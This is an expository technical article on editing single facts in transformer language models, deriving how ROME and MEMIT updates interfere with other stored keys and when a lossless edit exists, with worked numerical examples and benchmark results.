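# Editing one fact in a language model without disturbing others: superposition and interference

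## Facts, keys and edits in a transformer layer

Knowledge editing changes some of the weights of a trained language model so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, without retraining it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it has learned a fact if it completes sentences about that fact correctly. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model continues with "Seattle". The weights that produce this answer also affect answers about other towers, other cities and much else, so changing them to edit one fact can alter those answers too.

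In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine. They then prompted the edited model about Robert Millikan, another physicist, whose field the edit should not have changed. Two earlier editing methods, KE and MEND, which train a second network to predict the weight change, also moved Millikan into medicine. The method that Meng and colleagues proposed, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), kept the unedited model's answer, which was astronomy. Although that answer was wrong, ROME was right to keep it, because the preserved facts are all those that an edit should leave unchanged, and they are judged against the model's earlier answers, true or false.

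### What the layer computes

Inside a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each token of the text has a vector of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector step by step. Every layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) then works on each token's vector separately. MLP layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, according to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP layer computes

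$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad v = W k .$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector after a rescaling step. The first matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, expands it, typically to four times its length. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately. A common choice replaces negative entries with zero. The second matrix, $W$, brings the result back to the original length. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, $x$ has 1,024 entries and $k$ has 4,096.

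Everything nonlinear in the layer happens before $k$. From there on the layer only multiplies by a matrix, and this is what makes it possible to treat $W$ as a memory: a key $k$ goes in and a value $v$ comes out. A subject's key is the vector $k$ at the last token of its name, and its value is the vector that $W$ returns there. (Attention has "keys" and "values" of its own, which are unrelated.)

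Each key belongs to a subject, not to a single fact. GPT models read from left to right, so the vector at the end of "Pierre Curie" depends on the name and the text before it, but not on a later question about his field or birthplace. One value therefore has to contain everything the layer contributes about Curie. The preceding text changes the key slightly, so ROME averages the key over a small set of random openings. It then searches for a new value that makes the model answer "medicine", penalizing any change in how the model completes "Pierre Curie is a". Finally, it adjusts $W$ so that Curie's key returns the new value. The penalty guards against damage to the model's other knowledge of the subject. Such damage occurred when a different method edited a model to place Liberty Island in Scotland, and the model then wrote about the island as a university campus. An edit can also cause interference,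 an unwanted change in the output for another key, because the layer applies the same $W$ to every key.

### The matrix as an associative memory

The idea of storing many pairs in one matrix is fifty years older than ROME. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored each datum $x_p$ with its key $q_p$ by adding up their products, and recalled a datum by multiplying the matrix by its key:

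$$M = c\sum_p x_p q_p^{T}, \qquad M q_r = c\,\lVert q_r\rVert^2 x_r + c\sum_{p\neq r} (q_p^{T} q_r)\, x_p .$$

The first term of the recall is a scaled copy of the wanted datum. Kohonen called the sum after it crosstalk. Each of the other stored items contributes to this sum in proportion to the dot product of its key with the key used for recall. If all the keys are orthogonal (at right angles, with dot products of zero), there is no crosstalk. For example, if $c = 1$ and two keys of length one are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, their dot product is 0.6, so the first key recalls its own datum plus 0.6 times the other, whatever the two data are about.

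Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, reached the same construction from neuroscience. In his model, one group of neurons projects to another, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends. A stored pattern then evokes its partner plus a calculable amount of noise from the other stored pairs. He called the memory "interactive" because the traces interact in storage.

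A trained MLP resembles these hand-built memories partly because of how it is trained. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adds products of error signals and input vectors to a weight matrix, so the trained matrix is its starting state plus a long sum of the kind Kohonen wrote down. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) develops this equivalence for linear layers, and notes that the transformer's inventors pointed out a key-value reading of the MLP in 2017. But the equivalence holds for any linear layer, so it cannot show that the layer stores facts in particular.

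Geva and colleagues treated each hidden neuron as a separate memory, whose key is a row of the first matrix and whose value is the matching column of $W$. For 160 of these neurons, they retrieved the 25 sentence openings in the training text that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every neuron, such as openings that end in "substitutes" or that concern television shows. Yet a typical input activated hundreds of neurons at once, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single neuron. Because this counts against looking for a fact in one neuron, Meng and colleagues took the whole vector of hidden activity as the key, and treated $W$ as the matrix that comes closest, in total squared error, to returning the right value for every key. They noted that this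 differs from the per-neuron view, and the theory of editing uses their definition of a key.

The key-value view remains a model of the layer, which Meng and colleagues proposed as a hypothesis based on an experiment they named causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly and added noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored parts of the original computation to see which ones raised that probability. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten consecutive middle layers at the subject's last token raised it to 15.0%, recovering about a third of the loss. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect. In some prompts an earlier token of the subject was decisive, such as "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", and attention also takes part in recall. *Does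 Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where an edit succeeds, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

The equation $v = Wk$ is exact whatever $W$ stores, and so is any calculation of how a change in $W$ alters the output for a given key. But inferring that a fact is unchanged because the output at the subject's name is unchanged depends on interpreting $W$ as a memory.

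### Superposition of features and overlap of keys

Superposition means representing more features or facts than there are dimensions, so that their directions cannot all be orthogonal (at right angles to one another). A feature is a property of the input, such as "is in French". A network with three neurons has room for three orthogonal directions, so it can give three features a direction each and read any one without disturbance from the other two, but it cannot do this for six features. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) use this example to introduce superposition in *Knowledge in Superposition*.

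*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes a lower bound on interference from the theory of vector packings. Among $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least $\sqrt{(n-d)/(d(n-1))}$ in absolute value. For six directions in three dimensions the bound is 0.45, and the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron attain it exactly. A reading of one feature then picks up 45% of any other feature that is present, with a plus or minus sign. Interference can be much smaller in larger spaces. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, although the number of exactly orthogonal directions only equals it.

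Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks learn this arrangement in training. They gave a network five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This works because rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the small false readings that remain.

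Work on editing also uses "superposition" in a different sense. Hu and colleagues use "knowledge superposition" to mean that the keys of two facts are not orthogonal. They compare the keys after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that evens out the spread of the stored keys. Features add up within one activation vector and disturb each other when several are present in the same input, whereas a key is a whole activation vector. An edit to Curie's fact can affect Millikan's even if their keys never arise in the same text, because the same matrix multiplies both keys.

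Keys can also overlap without any superposition of features. Suppose that a layer had just three features, "physicist", "French" and "American", at right angles in three dimensions. If Curie's key were "physicist" plus "French" and Millikan's were "physicist" plus "American", the cosine between the keys would be 0.5, because the two men have a profession in common. Having more keys than dimensions also forces some overlap, but it can be small. One test set for editing has 20,391 subjects, too many for orthogonal keys with 4,096 entries, but the bound above forces a cosine of only about 0.014 on the worst pair. Any larger overlap would have to come from how the model places its keys, not from a lack of dimensions.

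### What it means to leave other facts intact

The strictest requirement is that the layer return the same value for every preserved key $k$, so that $W'k = Wk$, where $W'$ is the matrix after the edit. An edit is lossless if it meets this requirement and also produces the new value for its own key. Hu and colleagues also define losslessness by unchanged values. A weaker requirement is that the model give the same answers. The value for Millikan may then change, as long as the model still ranks the same answer first. Whether it does depends on the decoding margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. The broadest requirement is that the whole model behave as before in everything but the edited fact, including writing as fluently, reasoning as well and refusing the same harmful requests.

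Keeping the layer's outputs unchanged protects other facts only if this holds for enough keys. $W$ acts at every token, so the prompt "Robert Millikan's area of work is" sends a series of keys through the layer, and a guarantee for the key at the end of his name does not cover the rest. In practice, an editor preserves the outputs for a sample of keys.

AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, confines each weight change to directions that such a sample does not use, which by design keeps the sample's values fixed. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, used it to make 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. On prompts about neighbouring facts, the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edit's false one 89.5% of the time before editing and 69.0% afterwards. They also found that large-scale editing impaired reading comprehension,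 commonsense reasoning and the refusal of unsafe requests. So keeping a layer's values fixed for a sample of keys does not guarantee that the model's answers stay the same or that its general abilities survive.

### How benchmarks score an edit

Most studies of editing use two test sets and report three scores on each. Efficacy measures whether the edit works on the prompt used to make it, generalisation measures whether it also works on paraphrases of that prompt, and specificity measures whether it leaves other facts unchanged.

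ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is a set of questions and answers. Each record pairs an edit with a rephrased question and a randomly drawn question about a different fact, and all three scores are rates of correct answers. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder. It has 21,919 records, and the target of each edit is false, so that a model cannot score well just because it already gave that answer before the edit. To test specificity, each record includes prompts about neighbours, which are subjects that share the original answer. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbours might include the Louvre. An edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and a neighbour counts as preserved if the old answer stays more probable than the new one. The right answer does not have to be the most probable of all words, so a neighbour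 can pass even if the model now gives some third answer.

The choice of test facts matters a good deal, as the results of Meng and colleagues for single edits to GPT-2 XL show:

| Model | Specificity on ZsRE (%) | Specificity on CounterFact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 23.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 23.4 | 70.3 |
| KE | 24.9 | 30.9 |
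| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |

The scores compare the model's answers with the truth, and even the unedited model falls well short of 100 on both sets, so the drop from the first row matters more than the score itself. On ZsRE, scores hardly drop with any method. On CounterFact, three of the five methods lose more than 35 points. Suresh and Hariharan found the same difference with AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B, where specificity fell by about 20 points on CounterFact and rose by one on ZsRE. A good specificity score on ZsRE is therefore weak evidence that an edit did no harm.

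Meng and colleagues chose neighbours because they expected them to lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal space and so be more exposed to the edit. Two facts can have keys that are close together even if their content is unrelated, in the sense that the location of the Louvre does not follow from that of the Eiffel Tower. An edit to one fact may also fail to change another that is closely related in content. Meng and colleagues report that GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", and that changing both takes two edits.

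## How editing one fact changes the output for others

ROME maps the edited subject's key, $k_e$, exactly to its new value, $v_e$, while changing the values of the stored keys as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. We can calculate the interference at any other key directly from its exact solution.

### The ROME update

Let the columns of a matrix $K$ be the stored keys, and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already found the $W$ with the smallest total squared error, $\lVert WK-V\rVert^2$. Such a $W$ satisfies

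$$WKK^{T} = VK^{T}.$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should minimize the same error, but only among matrices for which $W'k_e = v_e$. A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$ with as many entries as a value, enforces the constraint. The condition for a minimum becomes

$$W'KK^{T} = VK^{T} + \Lambda k_e^{T}.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$ and leaves $(W'-W)\,C = \Lambda k_e^{T}$, where $C = KK^{T}$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, and choosing $\Lambda$ so that the constraint holds, gives the update:

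$$W' = W + \frac{\delta\,(C^{-1}k_e)^{T}}{k_e^{T}C^{-1}k_e}, \qquad \delta = v_e - Wk_e .$$

The column vector $\delta$ is the change the edit makes to the value of its own key, $k_e$. The row vector $(C^{-1}k_e)^{T}$ determines how strongly each incoming key triggers that change. Their product is a rank-one matrix, so the edit can move the output only along $\delta$, by an amount that depends on the key. The denominator scales the change so that $k_e$ receives exactly $\delta$.

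The matrix $C$ is the sum of $kk^{T}$ over all stored keys, so it measures how large the keys' components are in each direction. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the row vector would be $k_e$ itself, and the edit would affect other keys in proportion to their dot product with $k_e$, as in Kohonen's memory. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the parts of $k_e$ that lie along directions common among the keys, relative to the parts along rare directions. An edit to Curie therefore depends more on the distinctive parts of his key than on the parts it shares with most other keys.

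Nobody knows which keys and values a trained layer has stored. The formula doesn't need the values, because $V$ has dropped out, and it depends on the keys only through $C$. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys, collected at the edited layer while the model processed Wikipedia articles. They took keys from every token, not only from the names of subjects, so in practice the theory's "stored keys" are the keys of ordinary text. $C$ must be invertible, so the sample needs at least as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries (6,400 in GPT-2 XL). The scale of $C$ cancels in the formula, so an average over the sample works as well as a sum. The same estimate can be used for every edit to that layer.

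Even if $W$ was not optimal, the same formula gives the smallest total squared change in the stored values, $\lVert (W'-W)K\rVert^2$, that the constraint allows. If training left some values slightly wrong, the edit keeps them close to what they were.

### What another key receives

Multiplying the edited matrix by some other key $k_j$, and subtracting what that key returned before, gives

$$W'k_j - Wk_j = p(k_e,k_j)\,\delta, \qquad p(k_e,k_j) = \frac{k_e^{T}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{T}C^{-1}k_e}.$$

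This is the interference term of Hu and colleagues, and $p$ is the overlap coefficient. For the edited key, $p$ is 1. If $p$ is 0.3, the other key's value moves by 30% of the edit's change. If $p$ is negative, the value moves the opposite way, and if $p$ is zero, it does not move.

The disturbance is always a scaled copy of the edit. If an edit moves Curie into medicine, it also pushes a physicist whose key overlaps positively with Curie's towards medicine, rather than towards some arbitrary field. The size of the push doesn't depend on what the layer had stored about the other subject, because that value doesn't appear in the formula.

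Something similar happens when a model learns new facts by fine-tuning (further training on new examples). *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) derives, for a simplified model, that each new fact adds its error to every old one, weighted by the overlap of their keys. According to *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), the new answer determines how large the disturbance is, and key overlap determines which stored facts it affects. In its experiments, ranking four conditions with different keys by their overlap before training exactly matched their ranking by how much forgetting they later caused. This account predicts only such rankings, whereas the formula for a ROME edit gives the exact change in the layer's output.

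Keys must overlap somewhat for an edit to carry over to paraphrases. A paraphrase that changes the subject's name, or the text before it, produces a slightly different key, and $p$ determines how much of the edit reaches that key. *TANSAR* (2026), which builds a Kohonen-type external memory for a language model, attributes both generalization to paraphrases and crosstalk to correlation between keys. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as two requirements on $k_j^{T}C^{-1}k_e$, the numerator of $p$. It must stay above a minimum for every key that expresses the edited fact and below a maximum for every unrelated key.

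Measurements on the model LLaMA-2 showed that ordinary keys overlap too little between prompts about the same subject and too much between some different subjects. Yan and colleagues scaled the overlap so that an unchanged prompt scores 1. Rephrasing the subject's name generally reduced the score to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. Putting a long unrelated text in front of the prompt reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9. In one of their examples, an edit that moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica often fails when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia" instead. The formula explains such failures, because an edit adds a term to $W$ without erasing anything, so the old value remains almost unchanged in the output when $p$ is small. The keys of Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant also overlapped when they should not have.

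### An example with three keys

Suppose that a layer has two-dimensional keys and has stored three of them: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Editing the fact at $(1,0)$ uses the vector $C^{-1}k_e = (2/3,\,-1/3)$. Its dot products with $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are $2/3$, $-1/3$ and $1/3$. Dividing these by $2/3$ gives overlap coefficients of $1$ for the edited key, $-0.5$ for $(0,1)$ and $+0.5$ for $(1,1)$. The output for $(1,1)$ therefore changes by half as much as the edited output, and the output for $(0,1)$ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

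The change at $(0,1)$ may be surprising, since that key is at right angles to the edited one. It happens because the layer is linear and $(1,1)$ is the sum of the other two keys, so the value at $(1,1)$ must equal the sum of the values at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the value at $(1,0)$ rises by one unit, at least one of the other two has to change. An update along the plain key, with $C$ replaced by the identity, would leave the value at $(0,1)$ alone and raise the value at $(1,1)$ by one unit, for a squared disturbance of 1. ROME changes each value by half a unit, for a squared disturbance of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, the smallest possible for any edit that makes the full change at $(1,0)$.

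### Whitening, and why the overlap is not symmetric

The factor $C^{-1}$ makes $p$ hard to picture, and whitening removes it. Let $C^{-1/2}$ be the symmetric matrix whose square is $C^{-1}$, and replace every key $k$ by $\tilde k = C^{-1/2}k$. The second-moment matrix of the new keys is

$$C^{-1/2}\,KK^{T}\,C^{-1/2} = C^{-1/2}\,C\,C^{-1/2} = I,$$

which means that the stored keys, taken together, now use every direction equally. In these coordinates the overlap coefficient is

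$$p(k_e,k_j) = \frac{\tilde k_e\cdot\tilde k_j}{\lVert\tilde k_e\rVert^2} = \cos\theta\;\frac{\lVert\tilde k_j\rVert}{\lVert\tilde k_e\rVert},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two whitened keys. So $p$ is an ordinary dot product, divided by the squared length of the edited key.

In the example, whitening divides the component of each key along $(1,1)$ by $\sqrt3$ and leaves the component along $(1,-1)$ unchanged. The three whitened keys have equal length. The whitened $(1,1)$ is at 60 degrees to each of the other two, which were at right angles to each other before whitening and are now 120 degrees apart. The cosines of 60 and 120 degrees are the coefficients $0.5$ and $-0.5$. The angles between the original keys are therefore a poor guide to the interference that a ROME edit causes.

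The formula divides by the length of the edited key only, so $p(k_i,k_j)$ and $p(k_j,k_i)$ differ whenever the two whitened keys differ in length. If one whitened key is twice as long as another and points the same way, an edit that changes the shorter key's value by $\delta$ changes the longer key's value by $2\delta$, while an edit that changes the longer key's value by $\delta$ changes the shorter key's value by only $\delta/2$. $p$ can therefore exceed 1, although it is natural to read it as a fraction.

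In the example with three keys, $p$ is the same in both directions because the whitened keys all have the same length, but in real models it can differ. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Hu and colleagues found that $p$ was 0.98 from the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky to the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and 0.87 in the other direction. These values imply that the cosine between the two whitened keys is about 0.92 and that Bukovsky's key is about 6% longer. An edit to Mayakovsky in that layer would change Bukovsky's value almost as much as Mayakovsky's. Most pairs of facts overlap far less than these two.

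### Several edits in succession

In sequential editing, each edit starts from the matrix that the last one left behind. Hu and colleagues write $W_i$ for the matrix after $i$ edits, and keep $C$ fixed throughout. The change that edit $i$ makes to its own value is then $\delta_i = v_{e_i} - W_{i-1}k_{e_i}$. Every edit adds one rank-one term to the matrix, so the disturbances add up. For an original fact with key $k_j$, the total after $n$ edits is

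$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i},k_j)\,\delta_i .$$

A fact that was itself the subject of edit $j$ had exactly the right value at that moment, so only later edits count against it:

$$\sum_{i=j+1}^{n} p(k_{e_i},k_{e_j})\,\delta_i .$$

After 100 edits, an original fact has been disturbed 100 times, the first edit 99 times, and the most recent edit not at all. Early edits therefore tend to degrade the most, though not always, because the disturbances have signs and directions and can partly cancel. The total disturbance after thousands of edits depends on how often they cancel.

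The three keys show the effect with only two edits. Let each value be a single number, starting at 0, and let the edits set first the value at $(1,0)$ and then the value at $(0,1)$ to 1:

| | Value at (1,0) | Value at (0,1) | Value at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the edit at (1,0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the edit at (0,1) | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The later edit has undone three quarters of the earlier one. This is partly because the earlier edit had lowered the value at $(0,1)$ to $-0.5$, so the later one had to raise it by 1.5 instead of 1. Interference makes later edits larger, which in turn increases interference. The two edits are compatible, since the matrix $W = (1, 1)$ satisfies both. Sequential ROME does not find this matrix because each edit imposes only its own constraint and lets the previously edited value change like any other stored value.

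Two edits to the same subject are harder to keep separate because their keys are nearly the same. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports results from editing pairs of facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. When both facts concerned the same subject, the cosine between their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the facts concerned different subjects. If the keys are identical, $p$ is 1, so the earlier answer is lost unless the later edit's value also contains it.

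An editor could protect earlier edits by giving their keys more weight in $C$. *Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory layer for sequence models that works this way. The layer is derived from the Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as data arrive. Its interference has the same form as $p$, with $C^{-1}$ replaced by a matrix $P$ that measures the remaining uncertainty along each direction. Every write reduces the uncertainty along its own key, so later writes change the output for that key less. In the paper's example, two keys of length one have a dot product of about 0.77. After repeated writes to one key, a single write to the other passed on about 25% of its change to the first. The delta rule, which updates along the plain key and doesn't track uncertainty, would have passed on 77%.

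### Edits made as a batch

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stores many new facts at once and drops the requirement that they hold exactly. It minimizes one sum of squared errors over $n$ old pairs and $u$ new ones:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W'k_i-v_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\lVert W'k_i-v_i\rVert^2 .$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference from ROME: both methods balance preserving old facts against memorizing new ones, but ROME makes memorization an equality constraint, and MEMIT makes it another least-squares term. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ the changes they need, the solution is

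$$W' = W + R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{T}] .$$

The expectation is again an average over sampled text. In ROME the scale of $C$ cancelled, but here it matters because $\lambda$ sets how much weight the old facts get relative to the new ones. A typical value of $\lambda$ is 15,000.

For a single edit, this formula reduces to ROME's update multiplied by a factor below one. With $s = k_e^{T}C_0^{-1}k_e$, the edited key receives a share $s/(1+s)$ of the change it needs, and any other key receives $p$ times that. In the three-key example, with $C_0$ equal to the earlier $C$, an edit at $(1,0)$ achieves 40% of the needed change, while $(0,1)$ receives $-20\%$ and $(1,1)$ receives $+20\%$. These ratios are the same as before, so for a single fact the softer objective reduces interference only by making the edit smaller. Counting the needed change as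 one unit, the total squared error is 0.6 for this compromise, 1 for leaving the matrix alone and 1.5 for the exact edit.

The shortfall can be large at realistic settings. Averaged over the sampled text, $k^{T}\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{T}]^{-1}k$ equals the number of entries in a key, 16,384 in GPT-J. Dividing by 15,000 gives $s \approx 1.1$, so one edit to one layer, with a key of average whitened length, would make only about half of the intended change. MEMIT makes up some of this shortfall by editing several layers, six in GPT-J. Before updating each layer, it recomputes the remaining gap and divides it equally among the layers not yet updated.

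Solving for all edits together also lets the method account for overlaps among the new keys, which editing one fact at a time cannot do. Meng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 10,000 ZsRE facts in GPT-J. MEMIT, applied to the whole batch, reached 96.7% efficacy and 26.6% specificity, compared with 27.0% specificity for the unedited model. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, ended at 21.0% efficacy and 0.9% specificity, even though single edits do almost no visible harm on this test set.

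MEMIT has some advantage over ROME even without batches. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test in which both methods edited GPT-J one fact at a time. MEMIT's edits succeeded less often, but the model lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT. Smaller weight changes at each edit would produce this pattern, although spreading the change over several layers may also contribute.

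A batch removes the disadvantage of being early, since its edits have no order, but its members still disturb one another. Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, give a bound on this disturbance. Their method edits long passages by cutting them into segments and giving each segment its own key $k_t$ and its own change $\delta_t$. The update has the same form as MEMIT's, with $A = (\lambda C + \sum_i k_ik_i^{T})^{-1}$. Applied to the key of segment $j$, it produces

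$$\underbrace{\delta_j\,(k_j^{T}Ak_j)}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t\ne j}\delta_t\,(k_t^{T}Ak_j)}_{\text{crosstalk}}, \qquad \lVert\text{crosstalk}\rVert \le \sum_{t\neq j}\lVert\delta_t\rVert\,\lvert k_t^{T}Ak_j\rvert .$$

The bound follows from the triangle inequality, and crosstalk is smaller than the bound whenever the contributions partly cancel. It is the batch counterpart of Hu and colleagues' sum, with each change again weighted by a dot product modified by a matrix. It has no denominator because no constraint forces the signal to equal the full $\delta_j$. The matrix $A$ also includes the batch's own keys, so the calculation of each edit takes some account of the others.

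Tian and colleagues then treat the weight $\lvert k_t^{T}Ak_j\rvert$ as proportional to the plain cosine between the two keys, and conclude that orthogonal keys minimize crosstalk. This assumes that $A$ stretches space nearly equally in all directions, which it does not do in the three-key example. When a batch edits $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ together, with $\lambda C$ equal to the earlier $C$, the signal weight is 0.375 at each key and the crosstalk weight between them is $-0.125$, although their cosine is zero.

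AnyEdit++ also measures the similarity between keys with plain cosines. Its method splits a passage just before tokens to which the model assigns low probability. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting segments had less similar keys than fixed-length segments did. With the new splits, the average BLEU score, which measures word-for-word agreement with the target text, rose from 72.6 to 75.0. Reduced crosstalk could explain the gain, but the new splits could also have made each segment easier to learn, and cosines between unwhitened keys can't distinguish these explanations.

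## When the interference is exactly zero

An editor can change a fact stored in a single matrix without altering the value of any preserved key if and only if the edited key is not a linear combination of the preserved keys. The cosines between the keys do not determine whether such an edit exists.

### The condition for one matrix

Let $k_1,\dots,k_m$ be the preserved keys, and suppose the edit has to change the value of $k_e$ by some $\delta\neq 0$. A lossless edit exists if and only if $k_e$ is not a linear combination of the preserved keys.

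Suppose first that $k_e$ lies inside it, so that $k_e=\sum_j a_jk_j$ for some numbers $a_j$. If $W'$ is any matrix that keeps the preserved values, then

$$W'k_e=\sum_j a_j\,W'k_j=\sum_j a_j\,Wk_j=Wk_e .$$

The edited key still returns its old value, so the edit has failed. This argument applies to ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and every other way of changing $W$, whatever the rank of the change. In the earlier example with the keys $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, each key is a linear combination of the other two, so no method can edit one of the three facts without disturbing at least one of the others.

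Now suppose that $k_e$ lies outside the span. Subtract from $k_e$ its projection onto the span, and call the remainder $r$. This remainder is orthogonal to every preserved key, and it is not zero. The edit

$$W'=W+\frac{\delta\,r^{T}}{\lVert r\rVert^{2}}$$

leaves every preserved value alone, because $r^{T}k_j=0$. It also gives $k_e$ the full change, because $r^{T}k_e=\lVert r\rVert^2$.

Some layers add a constant vector after multiplying by $W$. If the editor can change that vector too, the same theorem holds with a 1 appended to every key, so the constant provides at most one more dimension.

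After each edit, its key joins the preserved keys, and their span grows by one dimension. If the preserved keys initially span 4,000 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional key space, at most 96 edits to different subjects can be lossless. The limit is the same whether the edits are made one at a time or in a batch.

In practice, a ROME edit always interferes with some of the keys sampled from text. Because $C$ must be invertible, the sampled keys span the whole key space. Any other key is therefore a linear combination of sampled keys, so an edit that changes its value also changes the value of at least one sampled key.

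### Linear independence is weaker than orthogonality

Kohonen obtained perfect recall when all the keys are orthogonal. Hu and colleagues write that lossless editing requires a model to store facts in orthogonal directions, but they mean orthogonal after whitening. This is a much weaker requirement on the original keys, which don't have to be orthogonal.

Take a layer that has stored only the keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The angle between them is 45 degrees and their cosine is 0.71. Here

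$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}k_e=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{ for } k_e=(1,0).$$

The dot product of $(1,-1)$ with $(1,1)$ is zero, so $p=0$ and the edit is lossless. An update along the plain key would again apply the entire change to $(1,1)$ as well.

The same happens with any linearly independent keys. If there are as many keys as dimensions, the whitened keys form a square matrix $\tilde K$ with $\tilde K\tilde K^{T}=I$. Because $\tilde K$ is square, $\tilde K^{T}\tilde K=I$ as well, so the whitened keys have length one and are orthogonal. With fewer keys, the argument works inside the subspace they span, where $C$ is invertible.

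The overlap coefficient between two keys therefore also depends on which other keys the layer has stored. For $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, it is 0 when the layer has stored nothing else and 0.5 when it has also stored $(0,1)$. The lossless edit above changes the output for $(0,1)$ by $-\delta$, which is harmless if no preserved fact uses that key.

In an experiment in *TANSAR*, a Kohonen-type memory stored values of length one under 1,024 random keys with 1,024 entries each. It returned each value with added crosstalk, whose mean squared length was also 1.00. When the keys shared topics, as the embeddings of related sentences do, the crosstalk's mean squared length rose to 4.20. A matrix fitted to the same pairs by least squares would return every value exactly in both cases, because the keys contain an independent random part that makes them linearly independent with probability one.

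Neural network researchers exploited this in the 1980s. *Associative recall of memory without errors* (1987) analyses a network that perfectly recalls any linearly independent set of patterns, up to one pattern per neuron. The network must also recover patterns from damaged versions, and it does this less well as the memory fills. In simulations with up to 400 neurons, the amount of damage it could repair shrank steadily, approaching zero at one pattern per neuron.

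*High Order Neural Networks for Efficient Associative Memory Design* (Guyon, Personnaz and colleagues, 1988) describes this limit for a basic network in which each pattern serves as its own key and the weight matrix is the projection onto the span of the stored patterns. Once the patterns span the whole space, this projection is the identity matrix, so the network returns any input unchanged, whether or not it is a stored pattern. Lossless edits are impossible at this limit for the same reason, because a matrix's outputs on a spanning set of keys determine the entire matrix.

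To fix this, they enlarged the keys by adding products of pairs of neurons, which raised the number of inputs from 30 to 465 in a network of 30 neurons. When 10% of the neurons started out wrong, the enlarged network recovered patterns with virtually no error even after storing 60 of them, whereas the basic network could no longer correct errors after storing 30. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer also allows more independent keys. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, it lets the keys span all 4,096 dimensions instead of at most 1,024, the length of the input vector.

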